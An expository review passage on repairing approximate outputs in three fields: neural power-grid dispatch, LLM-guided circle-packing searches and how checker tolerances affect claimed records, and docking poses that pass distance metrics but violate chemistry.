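Johnson and Shin wanted to know how much even the best adjustment would cost. They look for the smallest number of plants whose output must change, and then for the cheapest dispatch that changes only those plants. Solving this exactly would take too long on large grids, so they approximate it in two stages:

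1. They solve the full AC problem with a charge for moving away from the original dispatch. The charge starts very high, and they halve it repeatedly. The order in which plants begin to move gives a ranking of how useful it is to adjust each one.
2. They let only the top plants in the ranking change and find the cheapest AC dispatch, cutting off customers only as a last resort. They repeat this with different numbers of plants to find the smallest number that leaves every customer supplied.

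They applied the method to a public collection of test grids, starting from four kinds of approximate solution. Two come from *convex relaxations*, which loosen the AC equations to make them easier to solve. Another comes from solving the AC problem itself with a looser tolerance. They measured cost increases against an accurate AC solution.

| Starting point | Share of capacity in plants that must change | Cost increase |
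|---|---|---|
| DC model | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| Second-order cone relaxation | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| Quadratic convex relaxation | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| AC problem with a looser tolerance | 6.1% | 0.42% |

These figures are averages. On one French grid with 6,515 buses, the DC solution required changes at 152 plants and cost 1.95% more. The capacity percentages include a plant's whole capacity even if its output changes only slightly, so 15.6% is not the share of power that moved to other plants.

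The relaxations change slightly more capacity than the DC model but produce cheaper dispatches. Johnson and Shin suggest this is because the relaxations account for losses and reactive power, which brings the cost closer to the AC optimum.

Johnson and Shin describe their costs as a lower bound on what operators' adjustments cost in practice, but the bound holds only for adjustments to the same limited set of plants. If every plant could change, the repair could reach the AC optimum at no extra cost, but that would mean solving the original problem. The ranking is also approximate, so another set of the same size might be cheaper.

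They didn't test neural networks, but their results help show how much E2ELR's gaps matter. On five of the six grids, E2ELR came within 0.74% of the best DC solution, while repairing DC solutions for an AC grid added 1.10% to the cost on average. The test grids and cost measures differ, but the comparison suggests that a better network for the DC model would do little to reduce the larger error, which comes from the model itself.

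### Solving the AC equations inside the network

Another approach trains a network on the AC problem directly. Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UNION*, trained one network on seven grids at once, including the real Korean transmission grid with 4,492 buses. The network predicts only the plants' power and voltage settings. A built-in layer then uses Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the curved AC equations with straight-line approximations, to solve for the remaining voltages and flows. Gradients pass back through this layer during training, so the network learns how its settings affect the whole grid.

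The solution can still break a limit, such as the capacity of a line. Training discourages this with penalties that grow as long as violations persist. A separate repair procedure runs after training. It spreads any excess at one balancing plant over the others according to their unused capacity, much like Chen and colleagues' rule. It also adjusts voltages and shifts production to relieve overloaded lines. After each change, it solves the AC equations again and keeps the change only if the violations have shrunk enough. The procedure can fail, so it isn't strictly a repair operator.

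Park and colleagues tested 2,000 problems per grid, with demand varying by up to 10%. Before the repair, the network satisfied 99.73% of the constraints on average, but only 27.24% of its outputs satisfied all of them. A large grid has so many limits that even a tiny failure rate makes nearly every output infeasible. On their 2,312-bus grid, which has 8,778 limits, one failure in a thousand would leave about nine broken. After the repair, 99.56% of outputs were feasible, and the average gap barely changed, from 1.20% to 1.23%. The gap is the same whether a dispatch is 1% too cheap or 1% too expensive, so these averages don't show exactly how much the repair added to the cost.

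The success of the repair still depended on the quality of the raw output. Park and colleagues applied the same repair to CANOS, an earlier neural network that they had also trained on all seven grids. On the 2,312-bus grid, CANOS satisfied 98.22% of the constraints before repair, but only 19.95% of its outputs were feasible afterwards, compared with 96.95% for UNION. The high percentage of satisfied constraints did not indicate how hard the remaining violations would be to fix.

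In other cases, the choice of network did not affect how often the repair succeeded. When Park and colleagues removed one plant at a time from a 118-bus grid, the repair succeeded on 70.07% of problems for each of three networks. They conclude that the grid had too few ways to redirect the power. The repair changes only the plants' settings, so better predictions would probably not have helped.

Real changes to a grid were also harder to handle than variations in demand. Park and colleagues tested UNION on 116 hourly snapshots of the Korean grid, in which plants and lines went in and out of service. Without retraining, UNION's dispatches satisfied the AC equations in 92.24% of the snapshots. Of those dispatches, 72.9% were feasible after repair, or about 67% of all snapshots. With up to a minute of extra training before each prediction, UNION's dispatches satisfied the equations in every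 snapshot, and 82.8% were feasible.

The speed advantage is also smaller with the AC equations. On the three largest grids, UNION took about 0.11 seconds per problem, including repair, while the fastest conventional solver on a GPU took 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. That makes the network 5.5 to 11 times faster, compared with 100,000 times for the DC model. The DC figure, however, compared a GPU with a single processor core. Training the network took 175 hours.

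### Projecting during training

Several recent methods repair each output in repeated steps during training and can handle nonlinear constraints, such as those of an AC grid. FSNet (2025) takes many small steps that reduce the total violation. ENFORCE (2025) and SnareNet (2026) make a linear approximation of the constraints and move the output to a point that satisfies it, repeating this until the real constraints hold closely enough. All three backpropagate through the whole series of steps, which takes a lot of memory and time.

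Aebersold and colleagues propose a method called PAL, or projection-adaptive loss, that needs less computation. During training, it takes a single projection step and measures the violation that remains. The penalty for breaking a constraint in the raw output grows if the constraint is still broken by more than a set threshold, and shrinks otherwise. PAL also penalises the length of the step. Unlike E2ELR, it scores the cost of the raw output, so it doesn't have to backpropagate the cost through the repair.

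Aebersold and colleagues argue that tracing the cost through a projection can stall training. In the three-plant example, raising all three predictions by 1 MW leaves the projected dispatch unchanged, so its cost gives the network no information about the total. This does no harm there because the projection always corrects the total. With curved constraints, however, an early prediction may be far from the optimum, and the network may need to move it in the direction that the projection cancels. In a small test problem, scoring the projected output made the training signal about 10,000 times weaker, and the network barely improved. They suspect that ENFORCE and SnareNet avoid this problem because neither method enforces the constraints strictly until later in training.

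PAL's developers compared the methods on an AC grid with 57 buses and 576 constraints. The worst violation averaged 0.0015 for PAL and 0.0053 for DC3. A network trained with penalties alone and repaired afterwards averaged 0.38 and produced no feasible outputs. Repair after training had guaranteed a balanced dispatch on the DC model, but on this AC grid it could not do so from a poor starting point. ENFORCE and SnareNet failed to converge in training, and FSNet produced no feasible outputs. Because PAL's developers ran all these tests themselves, the failures of competing methods need independent confirmation.

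On this small grid, PAL took nearly four hours to train and DC3 nearly ten. The penalty-only network took just over a minute, but leaving repair out of training made it useless.

PAL's threshold also controls the trade-off between optimizing the objective and satisfying the constraints. On an artificial problem with one sharply curved constraint, a threshold of 0.0001 made all outputs feasible after repair, with an average gap of 2.69 in the problem's own units. A threshold of 0.01 reduced the gap to 1.23 and kept 99.2% of outputs feasible. With a threshold of 1, the gap fell to 0.78, but only 79.3% of outputs were feasible. Some of this last reduction in the gap may come from the infeasible outputs.

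## Circle packings found by AI-guided search

The circle-packing problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that none of them overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles can differ in size. If circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the problem is to

maximise Σ rᵢ subject to rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle, and √((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²) ≥ rᵢ + rⱼ for every pair.

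Overlaps are easy to repair because shrinking a circle never creates a new overlap, just as removing items never overfills a knapsack. The loss from the repair is the drop in the sum of the radii.

Nobody has proved which packing is best. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple upper bound. The circles' total area is at most 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.877. That is 9% above the best known packings, which reach about 2.636. Since the true optimality gap is unknown, researchers compare each new packing with the previous record.

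### How a language model finds packings

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, doesn't ask a language model for the positions of the circles. It asks for changes to a program that searches for them. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, describe the process:

1. The system draws several earlier programs from a database and shows them to the language model with their scores.
2. The model proposes edits to one of the programs.
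3. The edited program runs and outputs the circles' centres and radii.
4. A fixed checker tests the packing. If it passes, the sum of the radii becomes the program's score.
5. The program joins the database, which discards weak programs when it is full.

OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) developed ShinkaEvolve at Sakana AI to need fewer attempts. The system rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and relies more on the language models whose edits have helped most. It found its best packing within 150 rounds, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands of attempts. Wang and colleagues developed ThetaEvolve, which uses one small open model and can also train it on the scores during the search.

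In ThetaEvolve, a program scores −0.1 if its packing fails the check and −0.2 if it crashes or produces no packing. Any overlap beyond the tolerance therefore receives the same penalty, regardless of its size. The starting program arranges the circles in rings and shrinks any that overlap, but scores only 0.96. Shrinking can make a packing valid, but a high score also requires a good arrangement.

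The best programs from ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve use SLSQP, a standard optimisation routine that adjusts the circles' centres and radii together. Routines like this stop when the constraints hold to within a small tolerance, so the circles in their answers can overlap very slightly.

### The records and their tolerances

AlphaEvolve's checker has a tolerance of zero. OpenEvolve's lets circles overlap or stick out of the square by up to 10⁻⁶, or one millionth. Wang and colleagues give ShinkaEvolve's tolerance as 10⁻⁷, but Lange and colleagues write that they used OpenEvolve's checker with 10⁻⁶ for their main run. The last column of the table shows what would remain if every radius shrank by the full tolerance:

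| Packing of 26 circles | Score | Tolerance | Score after subtracting the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 | not given | – |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 | 0 | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, as found | 2.63598310 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.63595710 |
| ShinkaEvolve, after a smaller shrink | 2.63598284 | 0 | 2.63598284 |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run with a strict checker | 2.63597771 | 0 | 2.63597771 |
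| ThetaEvolve, highest score with tolerance | 2.6359857 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359597 |
| ThetaEvolve, claimed record after shrinking | 2.63598308 | 0 | 2.63598308 |

Some published figures for ShinkaEvolve don't match these. Wang and colleagues give its record as 2.635983283 in one place and 2.63598283 in another. Only the second agrees with the exactly feasible value that Lange and colleagues report, 2.635982839, so the first probably contains a stray digit. A later prize entry, *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2026), gives 2.63598325 without a tolerance, which is higher than either value in Lange and colleagues' original paper.

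### What the shrinking repair costs

If a packing passes a checker with tolerance t, subtracting t from every radius removes all the permitted violations. A circle that stuck out of the square by t now just touches the wall. Two circles that overlapped by t now have a gap of t between them, because the sum of their radii falls by 2t. With 26 circles, the repair lowers the score by 26t, which is 2.6 millionths for a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and 26 millionths for 10⁻⁶.

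Every radius counts equally in the score, so the score lost in a repair doesn't depend on which circles overlap. On a power grid, by contrast, the cost of a repair depended on which plants covered the shortage.

For example, the best valid packing of two circles puts them in opposite corners of the square so that they touch, and their radii sum to 0.586. A large tolerance of 0.01 lets them stick out of the square and overlap slightly, which raises the sum to 0.602. The repair lowers the sum to 0.582, which is 0.7% below the best valid sum because the circles now have an unnecessary gap between them.

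A gentler repair subtracts only t/2 from each radius. This removes all the overlaps, but circles may still stick out of the square by up to t/2. They then fit inside a square with sides of length 1 + t, so the repair scales that square and its contents down to the original size. In the example with two circles, this restores the best sum of 0.586. For 26 circles, subtracting t/2 from each radius reduces the sum by 13t and the scaling reduces it by about 2.6t, so the total loss is about 15.6t instead of 26t.

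This also limits how much a tolerance can inflate a score. With a tolerance of t, a packing can't score more than about 15.6t above the true optimum, because the gentler repair would then turn it into a valid packing that beats the optimum, which is impossible. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a search can gain at most about 16 millionths.

A new score under a lenient checker is therefore certain to beat an old record under a strict one if it leads by more than 26t, or by more than 15.6t with the gentler repair. If the lead is smaller, someone has to repair the packing and compare its repaired score with the record.

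### Which records survive

ShinkaEvolve's packing still beats AlphaEvolve's after its circles are shrunk to remove any overlap. Its sum of radii is about 120 millionths larger, and subtracting the full tolerance from every radius would reduce that sum by at most 26 millionths. Lange and colleagues found that shrinking each radius by 10⁻⁸, which reduces the sum by only 0.26 millionths, was enough to pass AlphaEvolve's strict checker. The circles must therefore have overlapped by no more than about 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fiftieth of what the lenient checker allowed.

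Lange and colleagues also ran the search with the strict checker from the start. That run needed more attempts and finished about 5 millionths below the repaired packing. They conclude that a search can use a relaxed version of the task and repair the result afterwards. One run of each kind is weak evidence, but the idea makes sense because a strict checker rejects even an excellent arrangement over an overlap of 10⁻⁹, so the search has no record of how good it was.

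ThetaEvolve's claim to have beaten ShinkaEvolve is much weaker. Its lead is about 0.24 millionths, but ShinkaEvolve's packing lost 0.26 millionths in the repair and scored higher than ThetaEvolve's record before it. Wang and colleagues note that the two packings look similar, and they may be almost the same arrangement, with the repair reducing the radii more in one case. Without a repair, guaranteeing such a small lead would require a tolerance below about 9 × 10⁻⁹.

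ThetaEvolve's highest score, 2.6359857, shows how a search can benefit from a lenient checker. It came from a run that trained the language model on the scores. Wang and colleagues point out that it beats AlphaEvolve's score by 97 millionths even after subtracting the full tolerance, but the reduced score is 23 millionths below that of ShinkaEvolve's repaired packing. The original score is 2.6 millionths above the record that Wang and colleagues claim after shrinking the circles. This difference probably comes from permitted overlaps, because a better arrangement should have produced a higher strict record. The training score did not penalize these overlaps, since it counted the enlarged radii in full.

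An error in a checker can do far more damage than a tolerance. Wang and colleagues found one in AlphaEvolve's code for another mathematical problem, where the goal is to find a function that keeps the largest absolute value in a list of computed numbers small. The code took the largest number and then its absolute value, so for 3 and −10 it would return 3 instead of 10. With the correct formula, AlphaEvolve's solution scored substantially worse than reported. Shrinking the solution slightly can't fix this, because the search had optimised the wrong quantity.

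### Setting the radii separately

Subtracting the same amount from every radius is simple, but it may shrink most of the circles more than necessary. If the centres stay fixed, the distances between them and to the walls are constants, so finding the radii with the largest sum is a linear program that a solver can solve directly.

In the *ExpEvolve* (2026) task, the program under development proposes only the 26 centres, and a linear program sets the radii. Any distinct centres inside the square then give a valid packing, apart from the solver's rounding, so the score depends only on the layout. In the terms used earlier, this is construction rather than repair. *EvoAlloc* (2026) includes a program from a similar search that arrived at much the same method. The program improves several starting layouts by moving the centres, then calls a linear program to set the final radii.

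### Packing with general solvers

Berthold and colleagues investigated whether packing needs a language model. They wrote the constraints almost exactly as above and gave them to two general-purpose solvers, SCIP and FICO Xpress. A typical run spent 5,000 seconds improving random starting points and up to 10,000 more on a global search. They note that the language model in OpenEvolve also eventually wrote the problem as an optimisation model for a standard solver.

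A packing of 32 circles in a square reached a sum of radii of 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. The difference of about 0.00163 is roughly fifty times as much as subtracting a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ from each radius would reduce the sum. Allowing the square to become a rectangle with the same perimeter gave 2.63930 for 26 circles, against a previous best of 2.638. Other packings in the square may also be improvements, but the source used for the older records gives only three decimals.

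Nonlinear solvers typically allow constraint violations of about 10⁻⁶, and Berthold and colleagues warn that solvers tend to use this slack to improve the objective. Some of their improvements were not much larger than this tolerance, so they required every published solution to satisfy every constraint with zero tolerance in double precision, the usual computer number format with about 16 significant digits.

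To meet this rule, they reduced the solvers' tolerance to 10⁻⁸ and tightened the constraints by enough that the original ones would still hold if the solver missed by that amount. This leaves small gaps between the circles. A final correction keeps the centres fixed and uses high-precision arithmetic to close the gaps:

1. Increase every radius by the same amount, as far as the original constraints allow.
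2. Go through the circles from smallest to largest and enlarge each one until it reaches its nearest obstacle.
3. Leave a safety margin of 10⁻¹⁵ for rounding errors.

This works in the opposite direction to ShinkaEvolve's repair: it starts from circles that are slightly too small and recovers some of the lost score. Enlarging the circles one by one is quick but may not give the best possible radii, because an early circle can take space that would have let several others grow.

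Berthold and colleagues add that passing their check does not prove feasibility in exact arithmetic. Double precision rounds numbers, so the check can miss a very small overlap. For example, circles with radii of 0.5 and 10⁻¹⁷ whose centres are 0.5 apart overlap by 10⁻¹⁷, but the computer rounds the sum of the radii to 0.5, so the pair passes.

A stricter check could test all 325 pairs of circles and 104 wall constraints without rounding. The stored coordinates and radii are all fractions, and comparing squared distances avoids square roots, so a program could do every calculation in exact fractions. If a packing failed, shrinking each radius by another 10⁻¹⁵ would reduce the sum of the radii by only 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, far less than any of the differences between records.

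### Records with a separate checker

In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite a packing program on an ordinary PC. The run cost $27.72 in language-model fees. A checker that shared no code with the packing program tested every result with zero tolerance and recomputed the sum of the radii. It also shrank the circles slightly to remove rounding errors.

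Sander submitted the results to Packomania, which Eckard Specht has maintained since 1998 to track the best known packings. The site accepted ten new records for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, with gains of 2.4% to 5.4%. Even the smallest gain, 0.125 for 101 circles, is more than a thousand times the loss from subtracting a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so these records don't depend on lenient checking.

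The language model contributed less to the new records than the paper's title suggests. The simple starting program, which tried many random layouts and set the radii with a linear program, had beaten all ten old records before the language model changed anything. Based on Sander's totals, the starting program accounts for roughly three-quarters of the combined gain, and the language model's changes for the rest.

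The old records were also weak. Adding a tiny circle to a packing of 101 circles gives a packing of 102 with a slightly higher score, so the record for 102 should never be lower than the record for 101. Yet the old record was 5.164 for 101 circles and 5.055 for 102, and the old records for 103, 105 and 106 were also below 5.164.

Sander found no improvement on smaller packings, which more people have studied. The results for 26 and 32 circles matched the records or came within a millionth of them. The technology company Cognizant (2026) claims a new record for 27 circles, but describes the numerical gain as small. Verifying such a small gain requires the full coordinates and a zero-tolerance check, because permitted overlaps can raise the score by more than the claimed improvement.

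## Predicted drug molecules that break the rules of chemistry

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Docking programs predict how a small molecule, the *ligand*, sits in a given protein. They output a *pose*, made up of the ligand's position, orientation and the twist of each bond that can rotate. Chemists use the pose to judge whether the molecule could become a drug and how to improve it.

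Classical programs, such as AutoDock Vina and Gold, try many poses and rank them with a *scoring function*, a formula that roughly estimates how strongly the ligand binds. The ranking is less reliable than the search. *AgenticPosesRanker* (Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill, 2026) cites a comparison in which the search found a pose close to the measured one in 85% to 99% of cases, but the scoring function ranked such a pose first in only 35% to 73%.

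Learned methods replace most of the search with a neural network. In *DiffDock*, Corso, Stärk and colleagues (2022) trained a *diffusion model*, which starts from random poses and improves them step by step. They reported a success rate of 38%, compared with 23% for the best search-based method and 20% for the best earlier network.

### How a wrong molecule can pass the usual test

These success rates depend on the root-mean-square distance (RMSD) between the predicted pose and the measured one:

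RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)/n)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i, with hydrogen atoms left out. Researchers usually count a pose as a success if its RMSD is at most 2 ångströms (Å). For comparison, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.54 Å long. The measured pose has some uncertainty too. Park, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blending Experimental Electron Density Information to Protein-Ligand Interaction* that it is usually a single model fitted to X-ray data, which can leave out alternative positions.

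Because the RMSD is an average, it can hide serious faults. Suppose a ligand has 25 non-hydrogen atoms. If 24 are exactly right and the last is 5 Å from its correct position, the RMSD is √(5²/25) = 1 Å. The pose passes, even if the misplaced atom is too far from its neighbors to be bonded to them.

The chemistry can also be wrong. A carbon atom with four different neighbours is *chiral*, meaning that its neighbours can be arranged in two ways that are mirror images, like left and right hands. In a 25-atom molecule, swapping two single-atom neighbours about 2.5 Å apart gives an RMSD of √(2 × 2.5²/25), or 0.71 Å, but produces a different molecule.

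A small shift can make the ligand overlap with the protein. Two carbon atoms that touch without a bond are about 3.4 Å apart. Moving the whole ligand 1 Å towards the protein could reduce this distance to an impossible 2.4 Å, yet the RMSD would be only 1 Å.

### What PoseBusters found

Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, showed how often this happens. Their program, also called PoseBusters, runs three groups of checks:

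- The predicted ligand must have the same atoms, bonds and chirality as the real one, and the same arrangement around its double bonds.
- Its bond lengths and angles must be within 25% of the expected range, its aromatic rings and double bonds must be flat to within 0.25 Å, and its energy must not be extreme.
- Its atoms must keep at least 75% of the normal contact distance from the protein's atoms, and less than 7.5% of its volume may overlap with the protein.

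The tolerances are generous. Nearly all the measured structures in the two test sets pass, so a failure usually means a real fault.

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five learned methods and two classical programs. The older test set, Astex Diverse, has 85 complexes (proteins with their ligands), and the learned methods had trained on most of them. The new PoseBusters set has 308 complexes released since 2021, which none of the methods had trained on. The table shows the main results:

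| Method | Astex, within 2 Å | Astex, within 2 Å and valid | PoseBusters set, within 2 Å and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 67% | 64% | 55% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% | 58% |
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% | 12% |
| Uni-Mol | 45% | 12% | almost none |
| TankBind | 59% | 5.9% | almost none |

DiffDock ranked first on the Astex set when poses were judged only by distance, but it fell behind both classical programs when poses also had to be valid. The other two learned methods, DeepDock and EquiBind, scored far below the classical programs.

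The comparison favoured the classical programs in that they searched only the region around the measured ligand, whereas DiffDock searched the whole protein. *Multi-scale Iterative Refinement towards Robust and Versatile Molecular Docking* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Vina's success rate rose from 10.3% to 45.0% when it was given the binding site. But the difference in search area can't explain DiffDock's fall from 72% to 47% on the Astex set, because both figures are for the same poses.

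Each method tends to break different rules. DiffDock takes the bond lengths from a ready-made model of the ligand and changes only its position, orientation and twists, so the bonds stay correct. Its main problem is placing ligand atoms too close to the protein. Yan and colleagues report that, on a version of the PoseBusters set with 428 complexes, it placed 162 ligands within 2 Å of the experimental pose, but 90 of those had this problem. Corso and colleagues had reported finding no intersections in DiffDock's predictions, though they may have meant ligands that intersect themselves.

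TankBind and Uni-Mol generate the bond lengths themselves and often get them wrong. Of the 64 ligands that TankBind placed within 2 Å, 17 had the wrong chirality, 19 were too close to the protein, and only 11 passed every check.

Corso and colleagues explain why older networks, such as EquiBind, make these mistakes. Training rewards a small average error, so if two poses are equally likely, the network predicts something in between. If a side group can point left or right, for example, the average puts its atoms in the middle, where they may collide with other atoms. A diffusion model can pick one of the two poses instead.

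### Repairing a pose by lowering its energy

Chemists often repair a pose with *energy minimisation*, in which a program repeatedly moves the atoms a little in the direction that lowers their energy, until the energy stops falling. The program calculates the energy with a *force field*, a formula for the energy of a group of atoms. Stretching or bending a bond raises the energy, and pushing two atoms into each other raises it steeply. In the usual formula, the repulsive energy of two atoms 2.4 Å apart is about 65 times as high as at 3.4 Å.

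Buttenschoen and colleagues minimised the energy of every method's poses on the PoseBusters set, holding the protein fixed. The share of DiffDock's poses that were valid and within 2 Å rose from 12% to 35%. DeepDock, TankBind and Uni-Mol also improved significantly, and Uni-Mol reached about the same level as DiffDock when given a tighter outline of the binding site. Gold and Vina, which started at 55% and 58%, did not improve but still beat every learned method.

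DiffDock's result suggests that most of its well-placed but invalid poses were easy to repair. The 162 ligands in Yan and colleagues' count are 38% of the 428 complexes, so 35% is close to the most that minimisation could achieve without moving more ligands to within 2 Å. However, the two test sets differ, and minimisation probably moved some ligands closer.

For example, one pose predicted by Uni-Mol had bent rings, an overlong bond and an RMSD of 2.0 Å from the measured pose. Minimisation flattened the rings, shortened the bond and reduced the RMSD to 1.1 Å, and the pose then passed every check.

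Minimisation can also spoil a good pose. One of Vina's poses passed every check at 1.9 Å, but minimisation moved it to 2.2 Å, which made it a failure. Minimisation is therefore not a repair operator in the strict sense, since it changes valid poses and can leave invalid ones invalid. Users also can't work out the damage in advance, as they can with shrinking circles, because the right pose is unknown.

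### Faults that minimisation cannot remove

Minimisation works well on stretched bonds, bent rings and small overlaps, because small movements can correct them while the energy steadily falls. A chiral atom with the wrong arrangement usually can't be corrected this way. If a, b and c are the vectors from the atom to three of its neighbours, a · (b × c) is positive for one arrangement and negative for its mirror image. To change the sign, the atom has to pass through the plane of the three neighbours, where the quantity is zero. This flat arrangement has a very high energy. Minimisation only lowers the energy, so it can correct the chirality only if the atom happens to start almost flat and moves to the correct side.

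The force field doesn't indicate which arrangement is right, either. A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy in isolation. A protein can make one fit better, but that doesn't remove the energy barrier between them.

Double bonds cause a similar problem, because the groups at their two ends can be on the same side or on opposite sides. One of DiffDock's poses, with an RMSD of 1.9 Å, put them on the wrong sides. *AtomSteer* (Cai, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) explains that shifting the few atoms around the double bond can't correct this without distorting the neighbouring bonds, so its method rotates the whole group at one end.

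A repair can also avoid these faults by going back to the original ligand. In Yan and colleagues' own method, DeltaDock, a network first moves the atoms freely. The program then takes the input ligand, whose bonds and chirality are correct, and twists its rotatable bonds to match the network's result. It minimises the energy only if the ligand still clashes with the protein. Nearly all the repaired poses passed the PoseBusters checks. On another set of 363 complexes, the repair lowered the share of poses within 2 Å from 44.6% to 43.3%, a loss of about five complexes.

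### Missing physics or hidden mistakes

Buttenschoen and colleagues conclude from their repair experiment that force fields contain physics that the learned methods lack. On this view, the network finds roughly the right place and the force field refines the details, as with the pose that moved from 2.0 to 1.1 Å.

However, minimisation can also make a wrong pose look plausible. A ligand in the wrong part of the protein usually has a low-energy position nearby too, and minimisation will move it there. Buttenschoen and colleagues' charts count valid poses only among those within 2 Å, so they don't show how many misplaced ligands became valid.

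Harris, Didi and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Generated Poses*, found this kind of masking in a related task. They studied models that generate a new ligand inside a protein together with its pose. Researchers often discard that pose, dock the new molecule again with a classical program and report only the result. Harris and colleagues developed a set of tests called PoseCheck to compare the poses before and after this redocking. PoseCheck counts clashes with the protein and measures *strain energy*, the energy that the ligand would lose if it relaxed on its own.

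| Model | Strain energy before redocking (median, kcal/mol) | Clashes before (mean) | Clashes after (mean) | Distance moved (median RMSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket2Mol | 195 | 5.62 | 2.98 | 2.57 Å |
| TargetDiff | 1,242 | 9.08 | 5.79 | 3.19 Å |
| DiffSBDD | 1,243 | 15.33 | 3.61 | 2.83 Å |
| Reference ligands | 103 | 4.59 | – | 3.07 Å |

DiffSBDD had the most clashes of the five models tested, but after redocking it had fewer than the reference ligands. Anyone who saw only the redocked poses would think the model had learned to avoid clashes with the protein. Redocking also moved more than half of each model's poses by over 2 Å, the threshold at which docking treats two poses as different. Because redocking is a new search in the same pocket, its result may depend little on the model's pose, which makes it closer to a repair-only baseline than to a repair.

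The distances are weaker evidence against the models because the reference ligands also moved by about 3 Å, so part of the disagreement may come from the docking program or the reference data. The missing hydrogen bonds, which help hold a ligand in place, are harder to attribute to those causes. On average, the reference ligands accepted 2.23 hydrogen bonds and the generated ones between 0.68 and 1.73, and redocking rarely fixed this.

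### Newer models that predict the whole complex

Since 2024, many researchers have used *co-folding* models, such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, which predict the protein and the ligand together. These models place every atom freely, and little in their training enforces correct chemistry. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 26% of targets from CASP15, a structure-prediction contest, none of AlphaFold 3's five predictions was physically valid. Cai and colleagues cite evaluations from 2025 and 2026 in which recent co-folding models got the chemistry or chirality wrong for more than half the ligands.

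Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues repair the structure while Boltz-2 is still generating it. The model takes 200 steps to turn random atom positions into a finished structure. During the last 40, their method pushes overlapping molecules apart and corrects the ligand's bonds, angles, flat groups and chirality, moving each atom by at most 0.45 Å at a time. The model undoes about 92% of each correction in its next step, but the rest accumulates. On four difficult targets, the overlap in the model's own predictions fell by 80% over the 40 steps with the corrections and rose by 12% without them.

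On targets where Boltz-2 had produced invalid structures, repair during generation made all of them valid, while applying the same correction once at the end made only 22% valid. Repeating the correction at the end raised this to 90%, but lowered a score for how well the distances between nearby atoms match the measured structure from 0.81 to 0.79. Conventional energy minimisation reached 88% and did the most damage to the most accurate structures.

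These results also show how many repaired structures are valid but misplaced. The table gives the best of five predictions for Boltz-2 and a similar model, OpenFold-3:

| Test set and model | Valid before repair | Valid after | Ligand within 2 Å before | Ligand within 2 Å after | Valid but misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters, single-chain proteins, Boltz-2 | 94.8% | 100% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 31.3% |
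| The same, OpenFold-3 | 85.8% | 100% | 81.7% | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| PoseBusters, multi-chain proteins, Boltz-2 | 50.0% | 100% | 62.1% | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| The same, OpenFold-3 | 58.5% | 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 26.9% |

The last column is 100% minus the share within 2 Å after repair. It covers targets with a valid structure among the five predictions but no ligand within 2 Å, so a user who sees only one prediction will probably see misplaced ligands more often than that.

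The repair hardly moved the ligands. It corrected physical errors in single bonds and contacts, but on the multi-chain proteins Boltz-2's validity doubled without any gain in correct placements. A user who takes validity as a sign of correctness would be wrong about more than a third of these targets.

An invalid structure may be a useful sign that the prediction is inaccurate. On the targets where Boltz-2 had produced invalid structures, 53% of ligands were within 2 Å after repair, compared with about 64% on average across the same four test sets. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. AlphaFold 3 already lowers its confidence score for structures whose molecules overlap. Repairing the overlap without recording it would remove that signal.

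Other repairs can also affect the placement. Boltz-2x adds penalties during generation to steer Boltz-2 towards valid structures. It also reached 100% validity, with small differences in placement that Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues attribute to noise. In one case, however, all five of its predictions had the same valid but incorrect pose, so the user lost the variation that might have revealed the uncertainty.

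### What a validity score leaves out

A validity score of 100% means only that a structure passed the checks used. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues measure validity with the same kinds of rules that their repair enforces, and note that this measure doesn't cover strain from twisted bonds or the protein's own backbone. They tested bond geometry, energy and packing separately and found no new damage.

Some evaluations check even less. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on drug discovery, takes the ligand out of each Boltz-2 structure and runs PoseBusters on it alone. A ligand that overlaps with the protein, which is DiffDock's most common fault, can then pass all 12 remaining checks.

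The common faults have also changed since 2023. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) reports that at most 3.2% of complexes from either its own model or Boltz-1x, an earlier steered model, failed the check for volume overlap with the protein. For both models, far more complexes failed because groups that should be flat were not. These figures are for the best of five predictions, so single predictions probably fail more often.

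*Blitz* (2026) points out that even complete checks don't give the success rate unless someone combines them with the RMSD for each prediction. If 60% of poses are valid and 60% have an RMSD within 2 Å, anywhere from 20% to 60% could be both. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) reports that the public benchmark Runs N' Poses includes both the RMSD and the PoseBusters results, so researchers can calculate this share for several co-folding models.

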